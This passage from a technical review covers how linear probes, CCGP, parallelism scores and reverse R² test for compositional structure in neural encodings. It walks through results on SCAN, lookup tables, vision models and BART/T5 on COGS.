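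What the probe tests therefore depends on which commands it is trained on. A probe trained on all nine commands tests whether flat boundaries can separate the verbs. If a combination is held out, the test is whether the boundaries that work for some modifiers also work for another.

A researcher can easily run the weaker test by accident. A random split of SCAN might put "jump twice and walk" in the probe's training data and "jump twice and run" in its test data. The probe would then have seen the phrase "jump twice" in training, even though the full test command is new. An encoder with an unrelated vector for every phrase could pass this test, so to rule it out, the researcher has to keep "jump twice" out of the probe's training data entirely.

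With few combinations, even a perfect score on the ordinary split means little. A linear probe on Lake and Baroni's 200-unit SCAN encodings can fit any labels for up to 201 combinations, unless their vectors happen to be affinely dependent. A high score then rules out only that the encoder has merged the classes or tangled them so badly that no flat boundary separates them.

### Cross-condition generalisation

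Neuroscientists have the same problem when they read variables from recordings of brain cells. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, turned the held-out test into a measure that they call cross-condition generalisation performance, or CCGP. They train a linear probe on some experimental conditions, test it on the others, and average over all the ways of choosing the training conditions:

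$$\text{CCGP} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{S \in \mathcal{S}} \text{accuracy}(\text{trained on } S,\ \text{tested on the conditions outside } S)$$

Their two monkeys saw one of four images on each trial and had to either release a button or keep holding it. The correct action for each image depended on which of two contexts applied, and the context switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials. The four images and two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Each division is a variable that a probe can be trained to read. Bernardi and colleagues trained each probe on three conditions from each group and tested it on the remaining two, which keeps the labels balanced and avoids the bias against "jump" in the example above.

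Shortly after the image appeared, an ordinary probe could read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but accuracy on held-out conditions (CCGP) was at chance. The activity in this region was therefore like the conjunctive code, at least with respect to context. In the anterior cingulate cortex, an ordinary probe also scored about 90% just before the image appeared, but CCGP was about 80%.

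Bernardi and colleagues also trained a small artificial network on images of handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to output whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. They then tested probes on its last hidden layer, using all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two groups of four. Ordinary probes could decode every grouping almost perfectly, including arbitrary ones such as 1, 2, 4 and 7 against 3, 5, 6 and 8. Only the two groupings that the network had learned to output had a CCGP significantly above chance. Judged by decoding accuracy alone, the network would have seemed to represent all 35.

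A related measure needs no probe. If an encoder marks the verb in a consistent way, then changing "jump" to "walk" should move the encoding in the same direction whatever the modifier is. The parallelism score measures this with the cosine between such changes:

$$\cos\big(h_{\text{walk twice}} - h_{\text{jump twice}},\ h_{\text{walk thrice}} - h_{\text{jump thrice}}\big)$$

The cosine is 1 for the additive code and 0 for the conjunctive one. A high score usually goes with high CCGP but does not guarantee it. For example, noise can push held-out conditions across the boundary if they lie much closer together than the training conditions.

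A purely additive code also has a testable limitation. Suppose "jump twice" and "walk thrice" are labeled A, and "jump thrice" and "walk twice" are labeled B. In an additive code, a linear probe's output for a command is a contribution from the verb plus one from the modifier. The outputs for the two A commands have the same total as those for the two B commands, because each pair contains the same verbs and modifiers. No probe can put both A commands above a threshold and both B commands below it, because the totals would then differ. A high probe score on this label therefore rules out a purely additive code, while a low score is what we would expect from one.

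In all three brain regions that Bernardi and colleagues recorded, probes could read nearly all 35 groupings. Average accuracy was between 0.70 and 0.75 before the image and about 0.88 afterwards, higher than in simulated additive codes that matched the measured CCGP for the context, the action and the reward. The recordings therefore fell between the two extremes, with some variables having a roughly consistent direction and each condition also deviating from the pattern in its own way. A network's encodings could easily be mixed in the same way, so it is better to ask how additive an encoding is than whether it is additive.

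### Two training sets, two kinds of novelty

The monkeys had practised all eight conditions, including those held out from the probe's training. Bernardi and colleagues assume that testing the probe on conditions new to it is a reasonable substitute for testing it on conditions new to the monkeys, and acknowledge that this assumption may sometimes fail. Experimenters who train a network from scratch don't need the assumption, because they control the training sets of both the network and the probe.

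| | Encoder trained on "jump twice" | Encoder not trained on "jump twice" |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe trained on it** | whether a boundary can separate the verbs in familiar commands | whether a boundary can separate them once a new command is included |
| **Probe not trained on it** | whether the encoder marks the verb consistently across familiar commands | whether it marks the verb in a new command as it does in familiar ones |

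The bottom right cell is the closest to compositional generalisation. A decoder that never trained on "jump twice" has to rely on what it learned from other commands, as does a probe that never trained on it.

The same choice arises for methods other than ordinary probes. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) searches a trained Transformer for a subnetwork that generalises, and uses the generalisation set to decide which parts to keep. The search therefore has access to the combinations withheld from the original training.

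Research on vision models has adopted the stricter split, which tests probes on combinations of concepts they were not trained on. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) trains one linear classifier for each concept on 10% of the combinations and tests it on a different 10%. In dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, the concepts are shape, orientation, size, colour and the two coordinates of position. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) uses a nonlinear probe but also tests it on unseen combinations. The nonlinear probe's extra power is less worrying with this split, because memorising the training combinations does not help with new ones.

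### Why random features are readable too

Even success on held-out combinations does not show that the network learned anything. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) argues that a linear probe could also read almost any smooth property of the input from a large enough set of random features.

A random feature is a function $\psi_\omega(x)$ of the input $x$ whose parameters $\omega$ are drawn at random. A wide untrained layer computes many such functions. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of them, and with enough different functions, some weighted sum will approximate the property.

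The formal version assumes that the inputs come from a compact space and that no feature exceeds $K$ in absolute value. It also assumes that the average of $\psi_\omega(x)\psi_\omega(x')$ over random draws is a continuous function $\kappa(x, x')$, called a kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are under the features. Each of the $k$ properties $z_1, \dots, z_k$ must belong to the family of functions that the kernel defines, with a norm of at most $R$. Roughly, $R$ is small if the property changes gradually between inputs that are similar under the kernel, and large if it changes abruptly.

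Let $f(x)$ be the vector of $d$ random features, scaled by $1/\sqrt{d}$. If

$$d \geq \frac{k K^2 R^2}{\epsilon\, \delta}$$

then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ there is a matrix $W$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_x \lVert W f(x) - z(x) \rVert^2 \leq \epsilon$$

The proof estimates an average from a random sample, as an opinion poll does. Each property equals an average over all possible random features, each multiplied by a coefficient. Drawing $d$ features and keeping their coefficients gives an estimate of that average, with an expected squared error of at most $K^2R^2/d$ for each property. Markov's inequality then bounds the probability of a large error. For two properties with $K = R = 1$, a squared error of 0.01 and 95% certainty, 2/(0.01 × 0.05) = 4,000 features are always enough, though far fewer may do.

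The proposition shows that a suitable $W$ exists, but it does not guarantee that a probe will find it from a limited number of examples. It is also of little use for properties with a large $R$. Replacing "and" with "after" in a SCAN command changes one word but swaps the two halves of the output. For properties that depend on such details, 200 random features might be far too few. We therefore need to measure how well an untrained encoder does on each property.

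Kutluozen and colleagues tested the argument on points in a square, where the two properties are a point's horizontal and vertical position. They converted each point into 256 fixed random cosine waves and fed these into small nonlinear networks. They left some networks untrained and trained others to output the point's position through a linear readout. A probe's R² is the share of a property's variance that its predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. R² was close to 1 for untrained networks with about 100 units or more. At those widths, the probe's score did not distinguish trained networks from untrained ones.

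### How much of the encoding do the parts account for?

The trained and untrained networks did differ in what else their encodings contained. A trained network's encodings could form a nearly flat, stretched copy of the original square, while the untrained network's formed a curved sheet, and most of their variation was not linearly related to the point's position.

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three measurements to detect this difference. The simplest is reverse predictivity. An ordinary probe predicts the properties $z$ from the encoding $f$, while a reverse probe predicts the encoding from the properties:

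$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert f - W_{\text{rev}}\, z - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert f - \mathbb{E}f \rVert^2}$$

Here $W_{\text{rev}}$ and the constant $\mu$ give the best linear fit. Reverse R² is the share of the encoding's total variance that is linear in the properties. Suppose 2 of the 200 numbers in an encoding equal the properties of interest, and the other 198 are unrelated to them but vary just as much. An ordinary probe has an R² of 1, but reverse R² is 2/200, or 0.01.

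In the simulation, with 1,024 units, reverse R² was about 0.2 for random features, 0.78 for networks trained in the ordinary way, and 0.99 for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The ordinary probe's R² was 1.000 for both kinds of trained network. Kutluozen and colleagues had expected weight decay to help, because reading a property from a direction with little variance takes large weights. The penalty discourages these, so training moves the property into directions with more variance.

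Reverse R² also distinguishes the two codes for the nine commands, if $z$ lists both the verb and the modifier. It is 1 for the additive code and 0.5 for the conjunctive code, because the conjunctive code's nine unrelated vectors vary equally in eight independent directions, and the verb and modifier together account for four of them. With ten verbs and ten modifiers, the conjunctive code's reverse R² would be only 18/99, or about 0.18.

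An intermediate value is hard to interpret on its own, since it depends on how many directions the encoding uses. The total variance splits into amounts $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$ along its principal components, the independent directions ordered by how much the encodings vary along them. Properties with $r$ independent dimensions can account for at most the share in the first $r$ components:

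$$R^2_{\text{rev}} \leq C_r = \frac{\sum_{i \leq r} \lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

Kutluozen and colleagues report the ratio $R^2_{\text{rev}}/C_r$ next to the raw value. Reporting only the ratio would be a mistake when testing for compositional structure, because the ratio is 1 for both the additive and the conjunctive code. In the conjunctive code, the verb and modifier have four independent dimensions and all eight directions have equal variance, so the ceiling is also 0.5.

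The next measurement, spectral concentration, asks whether the properties line up with the largest principal components. If $u_i$ is the direction of component $i$, then

$$\text{SC} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} R^2\big(u_i^\top f \text{ predicted from } z\big)$$

It ignores how much variance each component has, and measures what share of that variance is linear in the properties.

The last measurement is how well a probe transfers to new conditions, which extends the idea behind CCGP. For example, a probe trained on images in one drawing style should still work on images in another.

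### Results on vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues applied the measurements to pretrained vision models and to untrained networks with the same architecture. The table gives results for one of the models, DINOv3-B/16, as pretrained / untrained. SVG-World contains drawn scenes with people and animals in known positions, and CelebA contains photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The other three datasets are standard sets of single-object images. For those, Kutluozen and colleagues also trained probes on half of the combinations of two properties and tested them on the other half.

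| Images | Probe R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Probe R², held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | – |
| CelebA | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 | 0.15 / 0.02 | – |
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 | 0.08 / 0.41 | 0.42 / 0.17 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 | 0.26 / 0.24 | 0.95 / 0.96 |
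| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 | 0.26 / 0.27 | 0.85 / 0.61 |

On SVG-World, the pretrained model scores somewhat higher than the untrained one with an ordinary probe, but its reverse R² is about eight times as high. All six vision transformers had a higher reverse R² than their untrained versions. Still, the positions account for at most a fifth of the pretrained model's variance in this row, so the model is far from the flat sheet in the simulation. Larger models were not closer to it. From the smallest DINOv3 model to the largest, the probe's R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17.

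The pretrained model also had a clear advantage in transfer between drawing styles. With features averaged over the image, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles for the pretrained model, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one.

A high reverse R² does not prove that a network has learned structure. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, the untrained networks score far above the pretrained ones, apparently because the images are so simple. When a single object stands on a plain background, its position, size and colour account for most of the differences between images. On 3D Shapes, even the raw pixels have a reverse R² of 0.84, so an untrained network whose representations stay close to its input also scores high.

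The last column matters most for compositional structure. On 3D Shapes, a probe on the untrained network scored 0.96 on held-out combinations, slightly higher than a probe on the pretrained network. Success on held-out combinations rules out a purely conjunctive code, but the additive structure may have come from the input. The same is true of SCAN, because the encoder receives a separate vector for each word even before training. Researchers who test probes on held-out combinations therefore need an untrained encoder for comparison, just as they do with an ordinary split.

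Low values on reverse R² and spectral concentration rule out what Kutluozen and colleagues call a linear world model, in which most of the encoding's variance is linear in the listed properties. They don't rule out other structure, such as a property that the encoding represents faithfully along a curve.

Reverse R² also depends heavily on which properties the list includes. If $z$ contains only the verb, reverse R² for the additive code of the nine commands falls from 1 to 0.5, because the modifier accounts for the other half of the variance. In a long sentence, any single part might account for a tenth of the variance or less, even in a perfectly additive code. The numerical format of the properties also matters, and changing it reversed which network had the higher reverse R² for two of the six pairs of model and benchmark.

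The experiments cover only vision models. Kutluozen and colleagues expect the measurements to apply unchanged to language models, but a sequence-to-sequence model trained on SCAN or COGS would be easier to start with than most language models, because the grammar provides the full list of parts.

### What a low score leaves open

The encoding may contain the property in a form that a linear probe can't recover. Lee and colleagues cite work on the decoder-only models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B in which the days of the week lie on a circle. Whether a linear probe succeeds depends on how the days are labeled. A seven-way classifier can perfectly separate seven evenly spaced points on a circle, but a regression that predicts the day as a number from 1 to 7 has an R² of only about 0.66, because the last day is next to the first on the circle. Kutluozen and colleagues saw the same effect with hue,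 where the probe's predictions bent away from the true values at both ends of the scale.

A low score doesn't even rule out an additive code. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies superposition, in which an encoding has more parts to represent than it has numbers. For example, suppose an encoding is a single number, to which part A adds 1, part B adds 2 and part C adds 4. This code is additive, and every combination of parts has a different total, so someone who knows the three values can tell that 5 means A and C.

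A linear probe on a single number is a threshold. Suppose a probe is trained to detect B on five inputs, each encoded as the number in parentheses: nothing (0), A (1), B (2), A with B (3), and B with C (6). A threshold of 1.5 classifies all five correctly. But it also gives false positives for C alone (4) and A with C (5), so it gets only one of the three remaining combinations right. If each part had its own coordinate, a probe trained on the same five inputs would get all three right.

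Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran larger simulations, with up to 10,000 parts of which only a few were active at a time. An algorithm that was given each part's vector and searched for a small set of parts to explain each encoding was about 97% accurate on held-out combinations at every size. With up to 500 parts, a version that learned the vectors from data scored 92% and a linear probe scored 83%. With many more parts, this version failed to learn the vectors and scored below the probe.

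It is less clear how much superposition hurts linear probes on trained networks. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, a decoder-only model, the algorithm with learned vectors averaged 95.8% and the linear probe 95.6%. These tasks do not hold out combinations, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that does so for natural language. The problem is probably mild for SCAN, because its 13 words in up to nine positions make 117 possible word-position pairs, fewer than the 200 numbers in Lake and Baroni's encodings. A bigger vocabulary or longer sentences would soon bring the number of pairs above 200.

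The researcher may also have probed the wrong vector. When Kutluozen and colleagues switched from the vision model's summary vector to an average over all parts of the image, using the same network and images, R² rose from 0.87 to 0.91 for the positions of animals but fell from 0.89 to 0.77 for the positions of people. The choice of layer also matters. In the studies of language models that Lee and colleagues review, probes for sentiment do best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. In a sequence-to-sequence Transformer, the decoder can use the vectors of all the words, so a probe's failure on the last word's vector is weak evidence about what the decoder could find elsewhere.

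Another possibility is that the network divides up the input differently from the label, as with the Othello model that tracked "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Kutluozen and colleagues give an example closer to sentence structure, using drawings of faces. When a drawing showed one face, a linear probe recovered all nine geometric properties almost perfectly, with correlations of at least 0.98. When it showed two, R² was no higher than about 0.45 for any property. The labels numbered the faces from left to right, so the probe had to recover both each property and which face it belonged to. They conclude that a single linear readout does not reliably connect properties with objects in either the pretrained or the untrained network. But the network may still keep the faces apart in some way other than by their order. In SCAN, a label such as "the first verb" similarly assumes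 that the encoder counts from the start. An encoder that counts back from the last word might represent every verb and still make this label hard to read.

How the probe is trained also affects its score. On SVG-World, Kutluozen and colleagues first used a fixed penalty on the probe's weights and got an R² of 0.33 for the untrained network. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, R² rose to 0.66. The untrained features had 14 to 29 times less variance than the pretrained ones, so the probe needed larger weights to read them, which the fixed penalty suppressed. Keeping the fixed penalty would have led them to greatly overestimate how much pretraining contributed.

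Too little data can have the same effect, and for held-out tests the number of different combinations matters as well as the number of examples. Suppose we train the probe for the nine commands only on "jump left", "walk twice" and "run thrice". The verb and the modifier predict the label equally well, so the probe gives them equal weight. On "jump twice", the verb points to "jump" and the modifier points to "walk", so the two labels tie even though the code is perfectly additive. Adding a few new combinations would help, but adding thousands of examples of the same three commands would not.

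*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* finds that, for every model, probe accuracy on unseen combinations improves as the training combinations become more diverse. Plotting a probe's accuracy against both the number of examples and the number of combinations can therefore help in interpreting a low score. If accuracy is still rising at the end of either curve, the low score is provisional.

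If the researcher has dealt with all of this and the score is still low, they can conclude only that a linear readout of that vector can't recover the property. Comparing splits can make this more specific. For example, a probe might be trained to distinguish "twice" from "thrice" in the network that never trained on composed "jump" commands. If the probe fails on "jump" commands after training on the other verbs, but succeeds when its training includes some "jump" commands, then the encoding distinguishes "jump twice" from "jump thrice" in a different way from "walk twice" and "walk thrice". The decoder trained on "twice" and "thrice" only with the other verbs, so it had no chance to learn to read the difference for "jump".

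## What have probes found in sequence-to-sequence models trained on compositional tasks?

Early probing studies used tasks so simple that researchers could write down what a network should have in memory after each word. Later studies used pretrained models and COGS, and their results are harder to interpret.

### Arithmetic and lookup tables

The arithmetic networks of Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema are an early example. They matched a running total better than bracket-by-bracket results. To keep a running total, a network must also track whether to add or subtract the next number. In (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the 3 follows a minus sign inside a bracket that itself follows a minus sign, so the network has to add it. A linear probe predicted whether to add or subtract with 98–100% accuracy on expressions of up to five numbers, and with 93% accuracy on expressions of nine, although the networks had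 trained on at most seven.

The networks did much worse on right-branching expressions, such as (8 − (2 − (5 + 1))), than on left-branching ones, and the running-total probe did poorly on them too. This was unexpected, because right-branching expressions should be easy for a network that keeps a running total. Such a network has to store the sign outside each open bracket so that it can return to it when the bracket closes, but in a right-branching expression all the brackets close at the end, so the stored signs are never needed. A running total therefore describes the network's method only roughly. Still, the probe and the network failing on the same inputs is some evidence that the network computes its answer from what the probe reads.

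Those networks output a single number, but the lookup-table task uses both an encoder and a decoder. Each of eight tables, t1 to t8, pairs every three-digit string of zeros and ones with another such string. *Transcoding compositionally* (Korrel, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "001 t1 t2", whose correct output is "001 010 111" because t1 turns 001 into 010 and t2 turns 010 into 111.

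Baan, Leible and colleagues (2019), in *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks*, compared five baseline models with five guided ones. All ten were recurrent models with attention and had the same architecture. The guided models had an extra training loss, introduced in *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance* (2018), that penalises attention to the wrong input word:

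$$\text{guidance loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \ln \alpha_t(c_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of output steps, $c_t$ is the input word that the decoder should attend to at step $t$, and $\alpha_t(c_t)$ is the share of the decoder's attention on that word. In the example, the decoder should attend to t2 while producing 111.

Baan and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict which table the model was processing. The results table gives averages over the five models of each kind.

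| | Baseline | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs of tables | 22% | 100% |
| Accuracy on pairs with t7 or t8, each seen only alone | 5% | 93% |
| Accuracy on t7 and t8 together | 2% | 87% |
| Probe on the encoder's hidden state | 98% | 100% |
| Probe on the decoder's update gates | 53% | 100% |
| Probe on the decoder's reset gates | 52% | 100% |

The probe identified the table from the baseline's encoder with 98% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for always guessing the most common table. Baan and colleagues had expected the probe to fail on this encoder, because they thought it memorised whole combinations and did not treat the tables as parts. But the probe reads the encoder at the table's own name, so it may only be recovering the input word.

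The decoder results look more informative. Gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of its old state a recurrent network keeps. Probes identify the current table from the decoder's gates perfectly in the guided models and only about half the time in the baseline. But guidance trains the decoder to attend to the current table, so information about that table reaches the gates at the right moment almost by design. The baseline's scores may also be too low. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema warned that a linear probe may not suit gates, because a network uses their values only after a multiplication and a nonlinear step.

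The guided models also stored the information in fewer units. Two encoder units were enough to reach 95% of the full probe's accuracy, compared with 35 in the baseline, and most of the units the probe relied on had unusually strong weights. When Baan and colleagues kept only the 5% of units with the strongest weights, accuracy on t7 and t8 together fell from 82% to 12% (the 82% seems to be an average over three of the five models). After retraining, the reduced network scored 92.5%. A few units can therefore do the task once retrained, but the original network also used others.

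The most useful experiment for interpreting the probes swapped encoders between models. Baan and colleagues put a frozen baseline encoder into a guided model and retrained the rest with guidance. Accuracy on t7 and t8 together was only 17%, although a probe could read each table from that encoder almost perfectly. A baseline model given a frozen guided encoder and retrained without guidance scored 2%. So the rest of a model may not learn to combine the tables even when a probe can read them from the encoder, or when the encoder comes from a model that generalises well.

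Korrel and colleagues found that less information can even improve accuracy. In their baseline, the decoder's attention retrieved the encoder's hidden states, which mix each word with the words before it. When it retrieved the plain word vectors instead, accuracy on held-out pairs of tables rose from 43% to 85%. The plain vectors contain nothing about the surrounding words, so missing information can't have been the baseline's main problem. More likely, the added context changed how a familiar table was represented in a new combination.

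### BART and T5 on COGS

The main probing study on COGS is Yao and Koller (2022), *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*. They fine-tuned BART and T5, two sequence-to-sequence Transformers pretrained on large amounts of text, and tested them on the COGS generalisation set. They also created versions of COGS in which the model outputs a syntax tree, or just the part of speech of each word, instead of a logical formula. The table gives the percentage of outputs that were entirely correct. The first three columns of figures show the structural types, and the last shows the average over the 18 lexical types.

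| Output | Model | Phrase modifying subject | Nested clauses | Nested phrases | Lexical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formula | BART | 0 | 0 | 12 | 91 |
| Logical formula | T5 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 97 |
| Syntax tree | BART | 0 | 9 | 22 | 99 |
| Syntax tree | T5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 99 |
| Parts of speech | BART | 0 | 6 | 19 | 98 |
| Parts of speech | T5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 98 |
| Parts of speech | most frequent tag for each word | 92 | 98 | 100 | 92 |

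Both models were at least 99% accurate on the ordinary test sets for all three outputs, so their failure on new structures is not specific to logical formulas. Length doesn't fully explain the failure either, because sentences with a modified subject are no longer than the training sentences.

In one of Yao and Koller's examples, "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", T5 produces a formula that treats "on" as the verb, with the baby doing something to the tray. Its syntax tree and list of parts of speech also label "on" as a verb. In the training data, a subject like "the baby" never has a phrase attached to it, so the verb phrase always comes next. T5 seems to have learned this pattern so firmly that it treats even "on" as a verb when it follows the subject.

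### Probing BART's encoder

Yao and Koller then asked whether the encoder loses the structure or the decoder fails to use it. They trained probes for two tasks on the frozen outputs of a BART encoder:

- The syntactic probe takes every span of words and predicts what kind of phrase it is, or that it is not a phrase. Its input is the difference between the encodings at the two ends of the span.
- The semantic probe takes every pair of words and predicts whether one is an argument of the other and in what role. In "Emma slept", for example, "Emma" is the agent of "slept". Its input is the two words' encodings joined end to end.

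Yao and Koller trained each probe on two sets of data. The original split is the ordinary COGS training set, which contains none of the new structures. The extended split adds 60% of the generalisation set to the training data and 10% to the development data. They tested every probe on the remaining 30% and counted a sentence as correct only if all of its labels were right.

| Probe | Encodings | Training data | Phrase modifying subject | Nested clauses | Nested phrases | Lexical |
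|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | BART | extended | 82 | 91 | 92 | 100 |
| Semantic | random | extended | 25 | 0 | 65 | 90 |
| Semantic | BART | original | 0 | 5 | 27 | 94 |
| Syntactic | BART | extended | 85 | 80 | 83 | 100 |
| Syntactic | random | extended | 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Syntactic | BART | original | 0 | 0 | 7 | 92 |

With the extended training data, the scores on BART's encodings are impressive, given that a sentence counts as right only if every pair of its words is right. A nine-word sentence has 81 pairs, counting each word paired with itself. If errors were independent, getting 82% of such sentences right would take about 99.8% accuracy on individual pairs. The longest sentences in the generalisation set have 61 tokens, or about 3,700 pairs.

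The strict scoring also exaggerates the gap to the random control. For the same nine-word sentence, a score of 25% would still mean 98.3% of the pairs were right. Most pairs have no relation, so a probe can get many of them right with little information about the sentence.

Yao and Koller describe the random control only as random vectors of the same size as BART's encodings, so it is unclear how the vectors were generated. If each word had a fixed random vector, the semantic probe could hardly score 90% on the lexical types, because one of its labels is whether a noun has "the" or "a" in front of it, and the noun's own vector would not contain that information. The random vectors probably included some information about context, as the outputs of an untrained encoder would. If so, this is a demanding control, since probes scored almost perfectly on wide untrained networks in the simulation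 by Kutluozen and colleagues.

Both probes have a hidden layer of 1,024 units, so these results don't show that the structure is linearly decodable. A probe of that size can also memorise a lot by itself, and Yao and Koller did not run a control task to measure how much.

For the semantic probe, however, a linear classifier on the joined encodings would have been a poor choice. It would score a pair by adding a contribution from the verb to one from the noun, so it would have the same limitation as a probe on a purely additive code. In "Emma said that Noah slept", it couldn't accept "said" with "Emma" and "slept" with "Noah" while rejecting both crossed pairs. The bilinear probe that Hewitt and Liang used for links between words doesn't have this limitation and would have been a simpler alternative to the hidden layer.

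### Does the decoder fail to use what the encoder provides?

Yao and Koller conclude that the BART encoder captures all the necessary information and that the decoder cannot use it to generalise. Their results support the claim about the encoder better than the claim about the decoder.

They may not have probed the encoder of the parser that failed on COGS. They describe the probed encoder as the "frozen pretrained encoder" and, in the appendix, only as the encoder of BART. Fine-tuning changes the encoder as well as the decoder, so the structure might be readable before fine-tuning and less readable afterwards. There is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to destroy it, but the probes don't rule this out. The pretrained encoder was also trained on vast amounts of English in which phrases modify subjects, so it is unsurprising that it represents such phrases well.

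When the semantic probe was trained on the same sentences as the BART parser, it scored 0, 5 and 27% on the structural types, while the parser scored 0, 0 and 12%. On the lexical types, the probe scored 94% and the parser 91%. The probe did much better only after training on about 12,600 sentences from the generalisation set, which the parser never saw. Yao and Koller acknowledge that the probe also fails to generalise from the original data. This failure weakens the case against the decoder, because it shows that a small classifier that generates no text fails in almost the same way.

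A fair comparison would give the decoder the extra sentences too. Yao and Koller's results include something close to this. In 2021, Linlu Qiu and colleagues trained a sequence-to-sequence model on COGS plus artificial examples with deeper nesting, and it scored 100% on all three structural types. According to a personal communication that Yao and Koller cite, the model handles nesting only up to the depths in its training data. So both the probe and the decoder seem to succeed only when their training includes the new structures. The subnetwork search in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* has the same weakness.

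The probe's failure on the original data doesn't show that the encodings lack a consistent marking for roles either. In COGS training sentences, the subject always comes directly before the verb phrase, so a probe can fit the data by detecting which noun is next to the verb. On "The cake on the table burned", this rule gives "table". The encoding might also mark "cake" as what burned, in the same way as in "The cake burned", but nothing in the training data favors a probe that uses that marking over one that uses word position.

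The part-of-speech results are better evidence for Yao and Koller's view than the probes are. A table that gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data scores 92% on sentences with modified subjects, while BART and T5 score 0%. The table learns from the same sentences as the models, so the training data support a rule that works on the new structure. This rule only requires the encoder to preserve the identity of each word, and it would be surprising if it didn't. The failure therefore probably lies in how the decoder produces its sequence. However, the table always gives exactly one tag per word, whereas BART has to keep track of its place in the sentence.

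### Adding the correct syntax to the input

Giving the model the correct syntax tree did little to improve its accuracy, which suggests that the decoder needs more than better information about structure. Yao and Koller retrained BART with the tree written into the input in both training and testing, so that "a rose" became "(NP (Det a) (N rose))". Accuracy stayed at 0% on modified subjects, rose from about 0% to 5% on nested clauses, and fell from 12% to 8% on nested phrases. Overall accuracy rose by 1.5 points, mostly because of the lexical types.

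Two other methods did no better. Training BART to predict syntax as a second task added 1.0 points overall, and using the syntax tree to restrict the encoder's attention lowered accuracy by 6.4 points.

Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, report gains of about 3 points from the same experiment with the tree in the input. Yao and Koller were both on that team, so this is not an independent replication. With 100 training examples for each critical word, their syntax-informed BART reached 85.9%, about the score a model would get by succeeding only on the lexical types.

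These experiments show that a lack of syntactic information is not the main obstacle, but they don't show whether the encoder or the decoder fails. A sentence with a modified subject has a tree that the model never saw in training, so its brackets also form a new pattern. The encoder might process that pattern incorrectly, or the decoder might fail to use the encoder's output.

Changing what the decoder has to produce made a bigger difference. Yao and Koller turned COGS into a question-answering task, where the model reads "The cake on the table burned" and the question "What was burned?", and must answer "the cake on the table". On modified subjects, BART scored 99% and T5 scored 100%. BART scored 59% on nested clauses and 69% on nested phrases, while T5 scored 95% and 97%.

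Yao and Koller take this as a sign that structural generalisation is hard only when the decoder's task is complex enough. They also point out that the questions allow shortcuts, since copying everything to the left of the verb gives the right answer here.

They therefore built a harder set of questions. In "Oliver said that Noah discovers a boy and slept", "slept" belongs with "said" because both are in the past tense, so what Oliver said was "that Noah discovers a boy". The first two verbs always differ in tense, and the last verb belongs with the one it matches. Training covers three of the four combinations of tense for the first and last verbs, and the test uses the fourth. BART scored 37% and T5 16%. On a similar set that used singular and plural instead of tense, BART scored 14% and T5 22%.

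Another result suggests that generating text is only part of the problem. Yao and Koller replaced BART's text output with a small classifier that marks where the answer starts and ends in the sentence. This model scored 100% on the ordinary test questions but only 6% on the held-out tenses and 0% on the held-out singulars and plurals. Guessing between the two plausible answers to each question would score about 50%.

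Scores this low suggest that the model consistently chose the wrong answer. A classifier that adds separate contributions from the tenses of the first and last verbs would do the same. It can't get all four tense combinations right, so if it learns the three in training, it gets the fourth wrong. The model may have failed because it generalized additively in this way.

### What the training data and output format explain

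Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, argue that models generalise to new words much better than to new structures because the training data varies words far more than structures. Type diversity is their term for the number of different ways the training set builds a given type of phrase. COGS has hundreds of nouns but only three ways of building a noun phrase: a name, a noun with its article, and a noun with a phrase like "on the table".

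Their preliminary experiment re-examined an earlier attempt to make COGS easier by adding phrases like "a man painting the spaceship" to the training set. They trained small Transformers from scratch and tested them on sentences where a phrase like "on the table" modifies the subject, a pattern that never occurred in training.

| "Painting" phrases in training | Meaning format | Accuracy on modified subjects |
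|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0% |
| In subjects and objects | different from "on" phrases | 32.0% |
| In subjects only | different from "on" phrases | 0.2% |
| In subjects and objects | same as "on" phrases | 83.8% |
| In subjects only | same as "on" phrases | 81.8% |

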